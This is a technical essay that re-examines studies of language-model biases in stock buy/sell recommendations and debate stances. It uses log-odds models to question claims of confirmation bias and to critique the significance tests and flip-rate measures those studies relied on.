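$$\pi = \frac{\sum_s N_{\text{buy}}^{(s)} - \sum_s N_{\text{sell}}^{(s)}}{\sum_s N_{\text{buy}}^{(s)} + \sum_s N_{\text{sell}}^{(s)}}$$

The sums run over the companies $s$. The researchers count only answers they could read as "buy" or "sell" in the denominator, so malformed replies don't pull the score towards 0. They call a model neutral if $\pi = 0$, meaning it gives each answer equally often overall, and they stress that this does not rule out other biases. For example, a model that always bought shares in technology firms and always sold shares in energy firms would be neutral if half the companies were in each sector, but its average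 absolute score would be 1.

Park and colleagues tested five open-weight models, of which Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Scout leaned most strongly towards buying. They then adjusted a single neuron in each model to bring it to neutral, which changed 32.5% of Llama 4 Scout's decisions. Turning one "buy" answer in a hundred into "sell" lowers the score by 0.02, so changing 32.5% of the answers can lower it by at most 0.65. If the adjustment did reach neutral, the model must have started at about 0.65 or below. Lee and colleagues had measured scores between 0.82 and 0.89 for a model of the same name. Even the general lean, which averages over thousands of answers, evidently depends on details of the test.

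Several things could cause a lean towards buying. Share prices have risen over most long periods, and the 427 companies had all stayed in the S&P 500 for five years, which a struggling company might not have done. A model trained on this information might therefore predict a rise. Brokerage analysts also recommend buying far more often than selling, and models may have learned to do the same from their reports. The prompt mentions "buy" before "sell" in its list of permitted answers, and unequal argument strength could also contribute. However, GPT-4.1 received the same prompts, and none of these factors was enough to make it favour buying overall.

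An experimenter can avoid the effect of a model's general lean toward buying by asking for a comparison, because a model that would buy everything still has to choose one firm. Dimino and colleagues always gave their models two firms and asked which was the better investment. They showed each pair in both orders, so a preference for the first name would help both firms equally. But a comparison can't show whether a model would buy both firms or neither, which an investor asking about one company needs to know.

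### Sectors, and the trouble with picking extremes

The sector findings also changed between the two versions. In the earlier one, Lee and colleagues found no sector that the models generally preferred, and the gaps between sectors were significant in four of the six models. In the conference version, they report that most models lean towards technology stocks and that the gaps are significant in all six.

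The earlier text contains these results for the sectors with the highest and lowest absolute scores. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large between two sectors if the model treated them alike.

| Model | Highest sector | Lowest sector | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Energy (0.96) | Consumer defensive (0.75) | 0.21 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3-235B | Utilities (0.65) | Consumer cyclical (0.41) | 0.24 | 0.003 |
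| DeepSeek-V3 | Technology (0.84) | Basic materials (0.63) | 0.21 | 0.014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Energy (0.54) | Basic materials (0.33) | 0.20 | 0.035 |
| GPT-4.1 | Energy (0.48) | Communication services (0.34) | 0.14 | 0.091 |
| Mistral 24B | Basic materials (0.47) | Communication services (0.32) | 0.14 | 0.124 |

Only DeepSeek-V3 has its highest absolute score in technology. The highest absolute score marks the sector on which a model is most consistent, which isn't necessarily the one it prefers. GPT-4.1 could have scored 0.48 on energy by regularly recommending that investors sell energy shares. It scored only 0.39 on technology, below its average, but technology could still be its preferred sector if most of those answers were "buy". This ambiguity hardly matters for Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which recommended buying almost everything. It matters most for the models that mix "buy"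 and "sell" answers, so it is not surprising that a common lean towards technology appeared only once the scores had a sign to separate the two.

Some of that lean toward technology firms may come from a preference for large companies, since several of the largest US companies are in the sector. Comparing technology firms with companies of similar size in other sectors would show how much of the lean remains after accounting for size.

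Changing the score did not fix a separate problem with the significance tests. Lee and colleagues compared each model's highest-scoring sector with its lowest using a t-test, a standard test for the difference between two averages. A t-test assumes that the researcher chose the two groups before looking at the results, but Lee and colleagues used the results to pick the pair with the largest gap out of the 55 possible pairs of eleven sectors.

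If a model has no sector preference, its eleven sector averages differ only by chance, but one will still be the highest and one the lowest. A t-test between those two will give a p-value below 0.05 about 68% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, if the sectors have equal numbers of companies and equally scattered scores. Testing six such models would give about four significant results on average, which is the number in the earlier text.

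Those four results may not all be due to chance. Tukey's method, a standard correction for comparing every pair in a set of groups, would keep the overall error rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.0013 for the extreme pair. Llama 4 Scout's gap probably meets that threshold, but the gaps for Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash do not. These three models may still have sector preferences, but the earlier tests are weak evidence of those preferences. The significant gaps in the conference version need the same correction before anyone can treat them as established.

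The size result is safer because there are only four groups. Chance would make the gap between the highest and lowest groups look significant about 20% of the time, and the corrected threshold is about 0.01. In the earlier text, four models had a significant size gap, and three of those gaps remain significant after the correction. The exception is Llama 4 Scout, at 0.015, whose gap was odd anyway because it lay between the groups with the second-largest and third-largest companies. In the conference version, the p-values are below 0.001 for all six models, including GPT-4.1, so the correction makes no difference. The largest companies also come out on top in every model, which is further evidence that the differences are not due to chance.

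Testing all the sectors together avoids having to choose a pair to compare. Dimino and colleagues did this with one-way analysis of variance, which compares the differences between sector averages with the differences among firms within a sector. The effect size, $\eta^2$, is the share of the variation among firms that sector accounts for, and it was between 0.16 and 0.31 for the four Qwen models. Random differences would produce about 0.05 with eight sectors and 150 firms, so these models show a real but moderate sector effect.

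The reported effects are larger, between 0.52 and 0.67, for industries, which are narrower groups such as regional banks or aerospace. These figures need more caution because having more groups accounts for more variation by chance. With 50 industries among 150 firms, the figure would be about 0.33 even if industry had no real effect. The industry figures may well reflect more than chance, but they don't show that industry matters two or three times as much as sector.

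Analysis of variance can show that some sectors differ, but not which ones. To claim that a model prefers technology, a researcher could name the sector in advance, or use half of the companies to find the favourite sector and the other half to test it. Retesting the same companies would be a weaker check, since a sector that ranked first because of a few persuasive arguments would probably rank first again.

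### Letting each investment style argue both sides

Investment styles allow a neater design than sectors. A company belongs to one sector, but either investment style can recommend buying or selling its shares. The momentum style follows the recent trend, and the contrarian style bets against it. Lee and colleagues therefore had the two styles argue opposite sides, with each arguing for buying in half of the cases and for selling in the other half. A style won when the model followed its recommendation.

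To see how the exchange cancels a general lean, take a model that answers "buy" 80% of the time regardless of the arguments. The contrarian view wins 80% of the cases in which it recommends buying and 20% of those in which it recommends selling, which averages out at 50%. Now take a model for which these win rates are 90% and 30%. The average is 60%, so this model does favour the contrarian view. If $w_{\text{buy}}$ and $w_{\text{sell}}$ are the contrarian win rates in the two halves, then

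$$\text{style preference} = \frac{w_{\text{buy}} + w_{\text{sell}}}{2} - \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{lean towards buying} = \frac{w_{\text{buy}} - w_{\text{sell}}}{2}$$

The model with win rates of 90% and 30% has a style preference of 10 percentage points and a lean towards buying of 30 points. An experimenter who had the contrarian argue only for buying would have measured a contrarian win rate of 90% and mistaken most of the lean towards buying for a style preference.

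A strong lean toward one answer can still hide a style preference. A model that always answers "buy" will have a win rate of exactly 50% for each style, regardless of any preference between them. If Llama 4 Scout bought as often in this test as it did in the balanced cases, about 93% of the time, its contrarian win rate could not have exceeded 57%. The win rates are therefore a poor basis for ranking the models by how much they favour contrarian investing.

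All six models favoured the contrarian view. Qwen3-235B did so most strongly, and DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 also showed a clear preference. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference between the win rates was negligible. The published abstract refers to "most models", but the conference version reports a statistically significant result for all six, using a chi-square test that compares the observed number of wins with an even split (p = 0.0052 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and p < 0.001 for the other five). There are only two styles, so the comparison did not require selecting an extreme pair.

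When a test has many trials, even a tiny preference can be statistically significant. If the test covered 4,270 decisions, ten for each company, a contrarian win rate of about 52.1% would be enough to produce Gemini 2.5 Flash's p-value. But the ten decisions are not independent, because they concern the same company. In the extreme case, where the model always gave the same answer for a company, there would be only 427 independent observations, and a win rate of 52.1% could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.38). The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is therefore compatible with no preference.

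The larger preferences are harder to attribute to chance, but they may partly reflect how the arguments were written, since the contrarian arguments still include replies to the momentum ones after the roles are swapped. A test in which the momentum arguments also include replies to the contrarian ones would show how much of the preference depends on this difference.

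## Testing how firmly a preference holds

A model that answers "buy" in every balanced scenario may have a strong preference or one just large enough to break a tie. To find out which, Lee and colleagues strengthened the case against the option each model leaned towards and counted how often its answer changed.

### More arguments or larger forecasts

The test covered only the companies in each model's highest-scoring group, such as energy companies for Llama 4 Scout. If a model prefers to buy them, reasons to buy are the supporting arguments and reasons to sell the counter-arguments.

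In the volume test, the counter-arguments outnumber the supporting ones. A prompt might contain two reasons to buy and three reasons to sell, each with a forecast effect of 5%. In the intensity test, both sides have the same number of arguments, but the forecast effect is 5% for each supporting argument and 6%, 8%, 10% or 15% for each counter-argument. Lee and colleagues used the volume test for preferences about sector and company size, and the intensity test for preferences between the momentum and contrarian styles.

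Both tests produce a flip rate,

$$\phi = \frac{N_{\text{flip}}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of trials and $N_{\text{flip}}$ counts those in which the model chose against its earlier preference. The word "flip" suggests a change of mind, but the prompt doesn't mention any earlier choice. A flip only means that the model answered an imbalanced prompt differently from how it usually answers a balanced one.

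One of the printed trials concerns Halliburton, an oilfield services company that the model had preferred to buy. The supporting argument is that new technology will raise the company's operating margin from 15.8% to 17%, which makes the shares worth 5% more than their price. One counter-argument is that the margin in its drilling division will fall from 15.8% to 14.6%. The other is that its cash flow covers its debt payments less comfortably than before. Each counter-argument implies a 5% fall, so the three forecasts add up to −5%. The model mentioned the problems in the drilling division but still chose "buy" and called the outlook "net positive".

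As with Diamondback, the arguments may not have been equally strong. The supporting argument is about the whole company's margin, while the first counter-argument is about one division's. An analyst who considered more than the stated 5% effects could reasonably give the company-wide figure more weight.

### The flip rates

When the prompt contained only counter-arguments, all six models had flip rates near 1.0. The rates dropped sharply when the prompt also contained any supporting arguments, even though the counter-arguments always outnumbered them. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which had the strongest preferences, had particularly low flip rates when the majority was small. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their answers more often, but still less often than Lee and colleagues expected.

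In the intensity test, flip rates rose gradually as the gap between the forecasts widened, but most models stayed below 60% even when the forecast was 15% in the counter-arguments and 5% in the supporting arguments. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had hardly any preference between the two styles, flipped much more often than the others. Qwen3-235B, which had one of the largest style preferences, was among the least likely to flip.

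Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' preferences develop into confirmation bias. In their interpretation, a model relies on arguments that agree with its preference and disregards the rest, especially when the preference is strong.

Part of the link between preference and stubbornness is built into the measure. A model that answers "buy" in 70% of balanced trials and "sell" in the rest would have a flip rate of about 30% before anyone added a counter-argument, while a model that always answers "buy" would start at zero. The model with the weaker preference will therefore tend to have the higher flip rate even if both respond to counter-arguments in the same way.

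The flip rates for investment styles could also reflect a general tendency to favor buying. If each style again argued for buying in half of the cases, a model that always answered "buy" would have a 50% flip rate at every intensity and a 50% win rate for each style. A flip rate below 60% might therefore come from a model with no strong preference between investment styles.

### What a lean alone predicts

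Lee and colleagues expected a majority of counter-arguments to change the answer, but this is a reasonable expectation only for a model with no prior opinion of the company. A simple model of the choice shows what to expect otherwise:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{buy})}{P(\text{sell})} = b + w\,(n_{\text{buy}} - n_{\text{sell}})$$

The left side is the natural log-odds of buying. Log-odds of 0 mean both answers are equally likely, and positive values favour "buy". The lean $b$ is the log-odds when the arguments balance, and the responsiveness $w$ is how much each additional argument moves the log-odds. The equation is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with every argument having the same likelihood ratio.

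Suppose that $b = 3$ and $w = 2$. The model then answers "buy" in about 95% of balanced trials, which corresponds to a bias score of about 0.9. These are its flip rates when the arguments change:

| Supporting arguments | Counter-arguments | Log-odds of "buy" | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5% |
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 73% |
| 0 | 3 | −3 | 95% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 27% |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 73% |

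Two counter-arguments alone flip 73% of the choices, but adding one supporting argument reduces this to 27%. The contrast looks like the one Lee and colleagues found, even though every argument in this model counts equally, whichever side it is on. The supporting argument has a large effect because it moves the log-odds of keeping the choice from −1 to 1, and probabilities change fastest near even odds.

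The lean also explains why models with strong preferences seem less responsive to arguments. A second model with the same responsiveness but a lean of 0.85 answers "buy" in 70% of balanced trials. With one supporting argument and two counter-arguments, the extra counter-argument moves both models by 2 units of log-odds, but the second model's flip rate is 76%, compared with 27% for the model with a lean of 3.

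The same model can describe the intensity test if forecasts replace the number of arguments. An argument with a 5% forecast moves the log-odds by 2, so each percentage point moves them by 0.4. With one argument on each side and a lean of 3, counter-forecasts of 6%, 8%, 10% and 15% produce flip rates of 7%, 14%, 27% and 73%. If the lean is 4, the last rate falls to 50%. Flip rates that rise gradually and stay below 60% at the largest gap could therefore come from a model that gives every percentage point the same weight.

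The tipping point $b/w$, the number of extra counter-arguments that would make both answers equally likely, is more informative than the flip rate. It is 1.5 for the model with a lean of 3 and about 0.4 for the model with a lean of 0.85. It also doesn't depend on temperature. For example, lowering the temperature to 0.6 divides both $b$ and $w$ by 0.6, so their ratio stays the same.

Experiments on other tasks support describing a model's choices in log-odds. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of how a particular persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, answers yes-or-no questions. They measured how likely the model was to answer the next question as the persona would. They assumed that the final log-odds were the sum of the initial log-odds and a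 term for the evidence in the examples. The resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. With more examples, the probability changed slowly at first, then rapidly near 50%, and then levelled off, as the equation implies. However, the examples all favoured the same persona, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the evidence conflicts.

### Entropy and hesitation

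Lee and colleagues also looked at how certain the models were. Before a model writes "buy" or "sell", it assigns a probability to each word. From these probabilities the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_{x \in \{\text{buy},\,\text{sell}\}} P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

The entropy is 1 bit if both words are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. Lee and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3, which has strong preferences, with GPT-4.1, which has weak ones. In balanced scenarios, DeepSeek-V3 had very low entropy and GPT-4.1 had high entropy. The pattern reversed when the counter-arguments outnumbered the supporting ones, as DeepSeek-V3's entropy rose sharply and GPT-4.1's fell.

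They suggest that DeepSeek-V3 experienced something like cognitive dissonance, the psychologists' term for the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. But the log-odds model produces the same reversal without any such conflict. These are the entropies for two hypothetical models with a responsiveness of 2:

| | Balanced scenario | One extra counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| Lean of 3 | 0.28 bits | 0.84 bits |
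| No lean | 1.00 bits | 0.53 bits |

The counter-argument moves the model with the lean back towards even odds, so its entropy rises. The model without a lean starts at even odds, so its entropy falls when the same counter-argument moves it towards "sell".

DeepSeek-V3's entropy rose, which is evidence that it did not disregard the counter-arguments. If it had, its probabilities would not have moved and its entropy would have stayed low. Its probabilities shifted, though seldom enough to change its answers. Log-odds would have been a better measure here because entropy doesn't show which option the model favors. A 73% chance of buying and a 27% chance both give an entropy of 0.84 bits.

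### When arguments do not simply add up

The equation predicts the same flip rate whenever counter-arguments outnumber supporting arguments by one. This is easy to check by comparing one counter-argument alone, two counter-arguments against one supporting argument, and three against two. If one counter-argument alone flips nearly every choice but two against one flip few, the equation is wrong, though not necessarily because of confirmation bias.

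A likelier reason is diminishing returns. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effect of the examples grew more slowly than their number. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) makes a similar assumption about models that learn a hidden structure from a growing sequence. In both cases the evidence term grows with a power of the number of items $N$, which gives

$$\log\text{-odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

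where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0, every item counts equally. A larger $\alpha$ makes each new item count for less than the one before. For a model that starts out sceptical, so that $b$ is negative, *Belief or Circuitry?* derives the tipping point as $(-b/\gamma)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$ items.

To apply this to a scenario with two sides, one can give each side its own diminishing returns:

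$$\log\frac{P(\text{buy})}{P(\text{sell})} = b + w\left(n_{\text{buy}}^{1-\alpha} - n_{\text{sell}}^{1-\alpha}\right)$$

With $b = 3$, $w = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, two counter-arguments alone flip 93% of the choices. Adding one supporting argument reduces this to 21%, a steeper drop than in the model without diminishing returns. The first supporting argument has more effect than the second counter-argument only because it is the first on its side. Two supporting arguments against three counter-arguments give a flip rate of 15%, which no longer equals the rate for one against two. This version treats both sides alike, and it reproduces the near-total reversal by counter-arguments alone and the sharp fall when a supporting argument is added.

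The lean may not stay constant either. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how likely a model thought a particular answer was, showed it a message proposing that answer, and measured again. Their main experiment used arithmetic problems and nine open-weight models. In simplified form, they found that

$$\text{final log-odds} = (1+a) \times \text{initial log-odds} + \text{effect of the message}$$

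Bayes' rule requires the weight on the initial belief, $1+a$, to be exactly 1, because new evidence doesn't make earlier evidence count less. The measured weights were between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models discounted their initial beliefs when a message arrived. For example, an initial lean of 3 would count as a lean of between 0.6 and 1.95. The discount was larger when the proposed answer appeared to come from a software tool than when it came from the user.

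When two different messages proposed the same answer, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, by 39% to 71% of the first message's effect. A message that repeated the previous one word for word had little additional effect. When the two messages conflicted, the later one tended to have a larger effect.

These messages contained proposed answers to problems with correct solutions, so the exact weights may not apply to arguments about shares. But they suggest that a lean measured in a prompt without arguments may not be equally strong in a scenario with five. It is safer to vary the number of arguments on each side and estimate the lean, the responsiveness and any diminishing returns together.

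The experimenter should also fit the equation separately for each company, because an average can hide differences between companies. Suppose a model has a responsiveness of 2 for every company, but a lean of 6 for half of them and no lean for the rest. One extra counter-argument flips 2% of its choices in the first half and 88% in the second. The average of 45% makes the model look moderately hard to persuade, which it isn't for any company.

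### What would show confirmation bias

A model with confirmation bias gives too little weight to information that conflicts with an existing belief, as *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) describes it. A lean is the existing belief itself. To show confirmation bias, an experiment therefore has to find that the same argument has more effect when it supports the lean than when it opposes it. This requires a separate weight for each side:

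$$\text{log-odds of the preferred option} = b + w_s n_s - w_c n_c$$

Here $n_s$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of supporting arguments and counter-arguments, and $w_s$ and $w_c$ are their weights. Confirmation bias means that $w_s$ is larger than $w_c$.

A single balanced scenario can't distinguish this from a lean. With two arguments on each side, a model with a lean of 3 and equal weights has log-odds of 3. So does a model with a lean of 1, a supporting weight of 3 and a counter weight of 2. Nor do low flip rates identify the biased model:

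| Supporting arguments | Counter-arguments | Flip rate, lean of 3 and equal weights of 2 | Flip rate, lean of 1 and weights of 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 5% | 1% |
| 0 | 2 | 73% | 95% |
| 1 | 2 | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 27% | 27% |

In this example, the model with confirmation bias flips at least as often as the model with equal weights in every imbalanced scenario, because its lean is smaller. The models differ most clearly in the balanced scenarios, where each argument added to both sides makes the biased model more confident but doesn't affect the other. Scenarios with one, two and four arguments per side would therefore be a simple way to tell them apart. A prompt with no arguments and prompts with only supporting arguments would help to estimate the lean and the weights separately.

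The effects should be measured in log-odds, because percentages make supporting arguments look weaker than they are. If a model already answers "buy" 95% of the time, a supporting argument with a weight of 2 raises this only to 99%, while an equally weighted counter-argument lowers it to 73%. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tracks how far a model's log-odds have moved as each piece of scientific evidence appears. This change is set to zero before the first piece, so that models with different initial beliefs are comparable.

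In a rough calculation from Xie and colleagues' PopQA figures, the effect of an extra passage depends on the model. When GPT-4 had one passage on each side, adding a second supporting passage raised its log-odds of keeping its remembered answer by 1.7, while adding a second contrary passage lowered them by only 0.6. For Llama2-70B, the supporting passage raised them by 0.7 and the contrary passage lowered them by 1.6, which is the opposite of confirmation bias. These figures are averages over many questions, so they are weak evidence of how either model treated a particular question.

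Another problem in the investment experiment is that supporting arguments are usually reasons to buy. If Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote better reasons to buy than reasons to sell, $w_s$ would be larger than $w_c$ for any model that leans towards buying. Testing companies that a model prefers to sell can distinguish this effect from confirmation bias. For those companies, confirmation bias would give more weight to the reasons to sell, while better writing would still favour the reasons to buy. GPT-4.1 is a good candidate for this test because it leans towards selling many of the smaller companies.

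A model that gives opposing arguments unequal weight is not necessarily making a mistake. A reader who knows a company well may doubt a report that contradicts everything else they know about it, and the arguments in this experiment were invented. To call the unequal weighting a bias, a researcher would have to show that the model discounts arguments against its preference more than their plausibility warrants.

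Another test would change the lean directly. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering, which modifies a model's internal activations, shifts its log-odds, and that this shift adds to the effect of the examples. Park and colleagues used a single neuron to bring models to an equal split between buying and selling. If the low flip rates come only from a lean, removing the lean for a company should raise them by a predictable amount. With a responsiveness of 2, one extra counter-argument would then flip 88% of the choices. A much lower rate would suggest that something besides the lean was limiting flips, as long as the adjustment had not also changed the model's responsiveness.

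### Evidence from other updating experiments

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured a model's initial belief separately and found the reverse of confirmation bias. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was right for a city, and recorded its confidence in each option. They then asked again, adding an answer that supposedly came from another language model with a stated accuracy. The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or hid it.

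With the first answer hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. For supporting advice the ratio was 1.095, so Gemma gave far too much weight to disagreement and roughly the right weight to agreement. Part of this difference could come from measuring confidence in percentages. If Gemma is 90% confident and receives supporting advice with 80% accuracy, Bayes' rule raises its confidence to 97.3%. Even a jump to 100% would be only 1.4 times the correct change, whereas an overreaction to opposing advice could produce a much higher ratio.

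But Gemma also switched answers when the advice gave no reason to. Advice with 50% accuracy carries no information in a choice between two options, yet Gemma switched more often than not when its initial confidence was below 77%. For advice with 60% and 70% accuracy, this threshold rose to 92% and 96%, whereas Bayes' rule would put it at 60% and 70%.

Opposing advice changed 39.2% of Gemma's answers when the prompt showed its first answer, compared with 85.0% when that answer was hidden. The added resistance from seeing the answer disappeared when the researchers attributed it to a different model. Kumaran and colleagues call this effect a choice-supportive bias, meaning that the model favors an answer because it already chose it. Lee and colleagues cite the bias as an example of how resistant to change models can be, but it can't explain their own flip rates because their prompts never showed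 a model its earlier choice. Their prompts resemble the hidden-answer condition, in which Gemma changed its answers too readily.

Advice with a stated accuracy differs from an argument with reasons. A model may also defer to another system for the same reasons it defers to a user. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether confirmation bias appears under other conditions.

Kawada and Kellis give an example of how a lean can resemble confirmation bias. When a message proposed the wrong answer that Gemma 4 31B most often gave on its own, the model accepted it in 65% of trials. It accepted similar wrong answers that it had not given before in only 6%. However, the model gave its initial beliefs less weight than Bayes' rule requires in the same experiment. It accepted the familiar errors mainly because it had already assigned them a high probability.

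*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for defeasible reasoning, reports more support for confirmation bias. In defeasible reasoning, new information can overturn a previously reasonable conclusion. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly classified a new fact as weakening a conclusion but still said that the conclusion followed. They may have given the fact too little weight, or it may have moved them in the right direction but not far enough to overcome their initial confidence, as with DeepSeek-V3's rising entropy.

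Researchers also use "confirmation bias" for a tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and learning whether they fitted. The models often proposed sequences that matched their current guess rather than more informative ones that might refute it. Instructions to counter this habit raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The investment experiment can't detect this habit because the models don't choose which arguments they receive. If an agent searches for financial news itself, a preference could bias both what it finds and what it concludes.

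### Models that add up the percentages

Lee and colleagues warn that their tests may not work for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Every argument contains a forecast in the same unit, so a reasoning model can add up the forecasts. Two reasons to buy and three to sell, at 5% each, come to −5%, so it answers "sell". Its flip rate would be 100% because of this arithmetic, not because its preference about the company is weak.

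A model that decides by adding up the forecasts could still have a lean. In a balanced scenario the sum is zero, so something else has to break the tie. If the model then always chose "buy", it would have a bias score of 1 and a flip rate of 100%. In the log-odds equation, its responsiveness would be so large that even a strong lean mattered only when the forecasts cancelled out. A high flip rate therefore doesn't show that a model has no preference, or that its preference is harmless. Real analysts' reports rarely express every consideration as a percentage of the share price, so the tie-breaking lean could have much more influence in practice.

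This may already affect the comparison between the six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B can both reason before answering, and it is unclear whether they did so in these tests. If Gemini 2.5 Flash added up the forecasts in some trials, that would help explain why it flipped so often in the intensity test, but its weak style preference would explain the flips equally well.

More reasoning seems to reduce resistance to new evidence in some cases. *DERELAB* found that extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. But a model that can work something out won't necessarily use the result. Kawada and Kellis gave models logic puzzles with proposed solutions that broke the rules. Qwen3-32B rejected every solution when asked to check it, but adopted every one when asked to solve the puzzles with the same solutions in the prompt. A model could similarly work out that the forecasts add up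 to −5% and still answer "buy".

An experimenter can check for arithmetic errors by asking the model to sum the forecasts in a separate prompt. If the model gets the sum right but chooses against it, poor arithmetic isn't the explanation. Removing the percentages would prevent the model from choosing by adding them up, but the experimenter would then need another way to establish that the arguments are equally strong. A compromise is to state the effects in units that can't be added directly, such as a change in profit margin on one side and a change in debt costs on the other. The model would then have to judge how much each effect matters, which leaves room for its preference to affect the answer.

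## Arguments on public controversies

Lee and colleagues invented their arguments and gave each one a forecast, so a model could decide by arithmetic. People have already written arguments about disputes such as gun control and school uniforms, but these have no common unit that a model could add up. Triedman and Shmatikov collected about a thousand of them to build MILLSTONE, which measures how much arguments change a model's answers. Its results are also relevant to measuring preferences because it includes balanced and imbalanced scenarios.

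### A benchmark built from a debate site

The 107 issues come from ProCon, a website on contentious US debates that belongs to Encyclopaedia Britannica. The site supplied 517 arguments in favour ("pro") and 498 against ("con"), all written by people and backed by citations. ProCon's questions, such as whether a vegetarian diet is "better for us and society", aren't neutral, so Gemini 2.0 Flash restated each issue as a choice between two opposing positions. It used six templates, consisting of three wordings with the positions in either order, and all of them require the model to pick a side.

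Each model answered under four conditions: with no arguments, with arguments for one side only, with three arguments for one side and one for the other, and with equal numbers for both sides. Triedman and Shmatikov drew the arguments at random, shuffled their order and ran every template 15 times, giving 90 answers per configuration. Five models answered questions on all 107 issues. To save money, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini were tested on only ten issues on which the other five strongly disagreed.

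In 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue (38.6%), at least 95% of the baseline answers fell on one side, before the model had read any arguments. All five models always supported police body cameras and always opposed school book bans. They also all agreed that artificial intelligence benefits society. They disagreed sharply on other issues. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured school uniforms in every answer, while Claude Opus 4 favoured them in only one answer out of six.

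That last fraction recurs suspiciously often. On medical marijuana and space colonisation, the average "pro" share across the five models was 83.3%, and on the Iraq War it was 16.7%. The models hardly differed on these issues, so it seems that five of the six templates produced one answer and the other produced the opposite. One wording may have reversed the answers of all five models, or there may have been a labelling error. The paper's appendix prints two versions of the fourth template, one in which "A" means "in favour" and one in which it means "against". If Gemini used one version and labelled it as the other, a model that always supported medical marijuana would appear to oppose it in a sixth of its answers, and the figure of 38.6% would be slightly too low.

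### The lean towards "pro"

All five models favoured the "pro" position on more than half of the issues. The share ranged from 57.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could be due to chance, to 78.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

"Pro" is whichever position ProCon's question affirms, so it has no fixed political meaning. Part of the lean may therefore come from the editors' choice of questions. Birth control, net neutrality and alternative energy all have "pro" sides that many people support. A model that consistently favoured popular proposals would lean towards "pro" on such a list, and that lean would reverse if the editors had framed every issue the other way round.

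A model might also tend to agree with whatever is proposed. This seems likely for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest "pro" share on eight of the twelve issues that divided the models most. It supported American socialism, standardised tests, fighting in hockey and the continued minting of the penny, an odd combination of views that a tendency to agree would explain.

Reversing a question shows whether a model's answer reflects a stance or a tendency to affirm. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them international disputes, and then reversed the framing. For example, one question was whether men and women should have the same rights, and its reversal was whether men should have more rights than women. A model that says yes to both contradicts itself. The reversal changed the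 model's stance in 27 of 216 cases. Mistral 7B accounted for eight of these and GPT-5 for two, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek had none. A tendency to affirm is therefore a problem in some models, but it can't explain most of the stances in that experiment.

### What the arguments changed

In MILLSTONE, answers generally moved in the direction of the arguments, and a single dissenting argument sometimes had a large effect. When given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law in 100% of its answers. Adding one argument in favour cut this to 6.7%, even though three arguments against it remained.

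The investment experiment produced the same pattern, and a lean would be enough to explain it here too, provided the lean had a larger effect than two arguments. The one favourable argument may also have been much better than the others. The example is the most striking of several hundred, although eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a lone argument moved the answers by more than 50 percentage points.

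Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers on removing historic statues show how imbalanced scenarios can reveal a lean that doesn't appear in the baseline. With no arguments, it split evenly. With three arguments for removal and one against, it supported removal 93.3% of the time. With the numbers reversed, it opposed removal only 59.4% of the time. If the two sets of arguments were equally strong and the model had no lean, the two figures should have been similar. The midpoint of the two results in log-odds corresponds to a 76% chance of supporting removal. Either Haiku leaned towards removing the statues when it had to weigh arguments, or ProCon's arguments for removal were more persuasive. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because ProCon's contributors wrote each side separately and nobody matched the arguments for strength.

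On some issues, one-sided arguments moved a model away from the position they supported. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 percentage points more favourable to a ban on TikTok after reading only arguments against one. Triedman and Shmatikov call such shifts strange, but most are too small to need an explanation. Haiku had 13 of them, averaging 1.1 points, or one answer in 90. Even the TikTok shift is only 11 answers in 90, and it is the most extreme of about a thousand comparisons.

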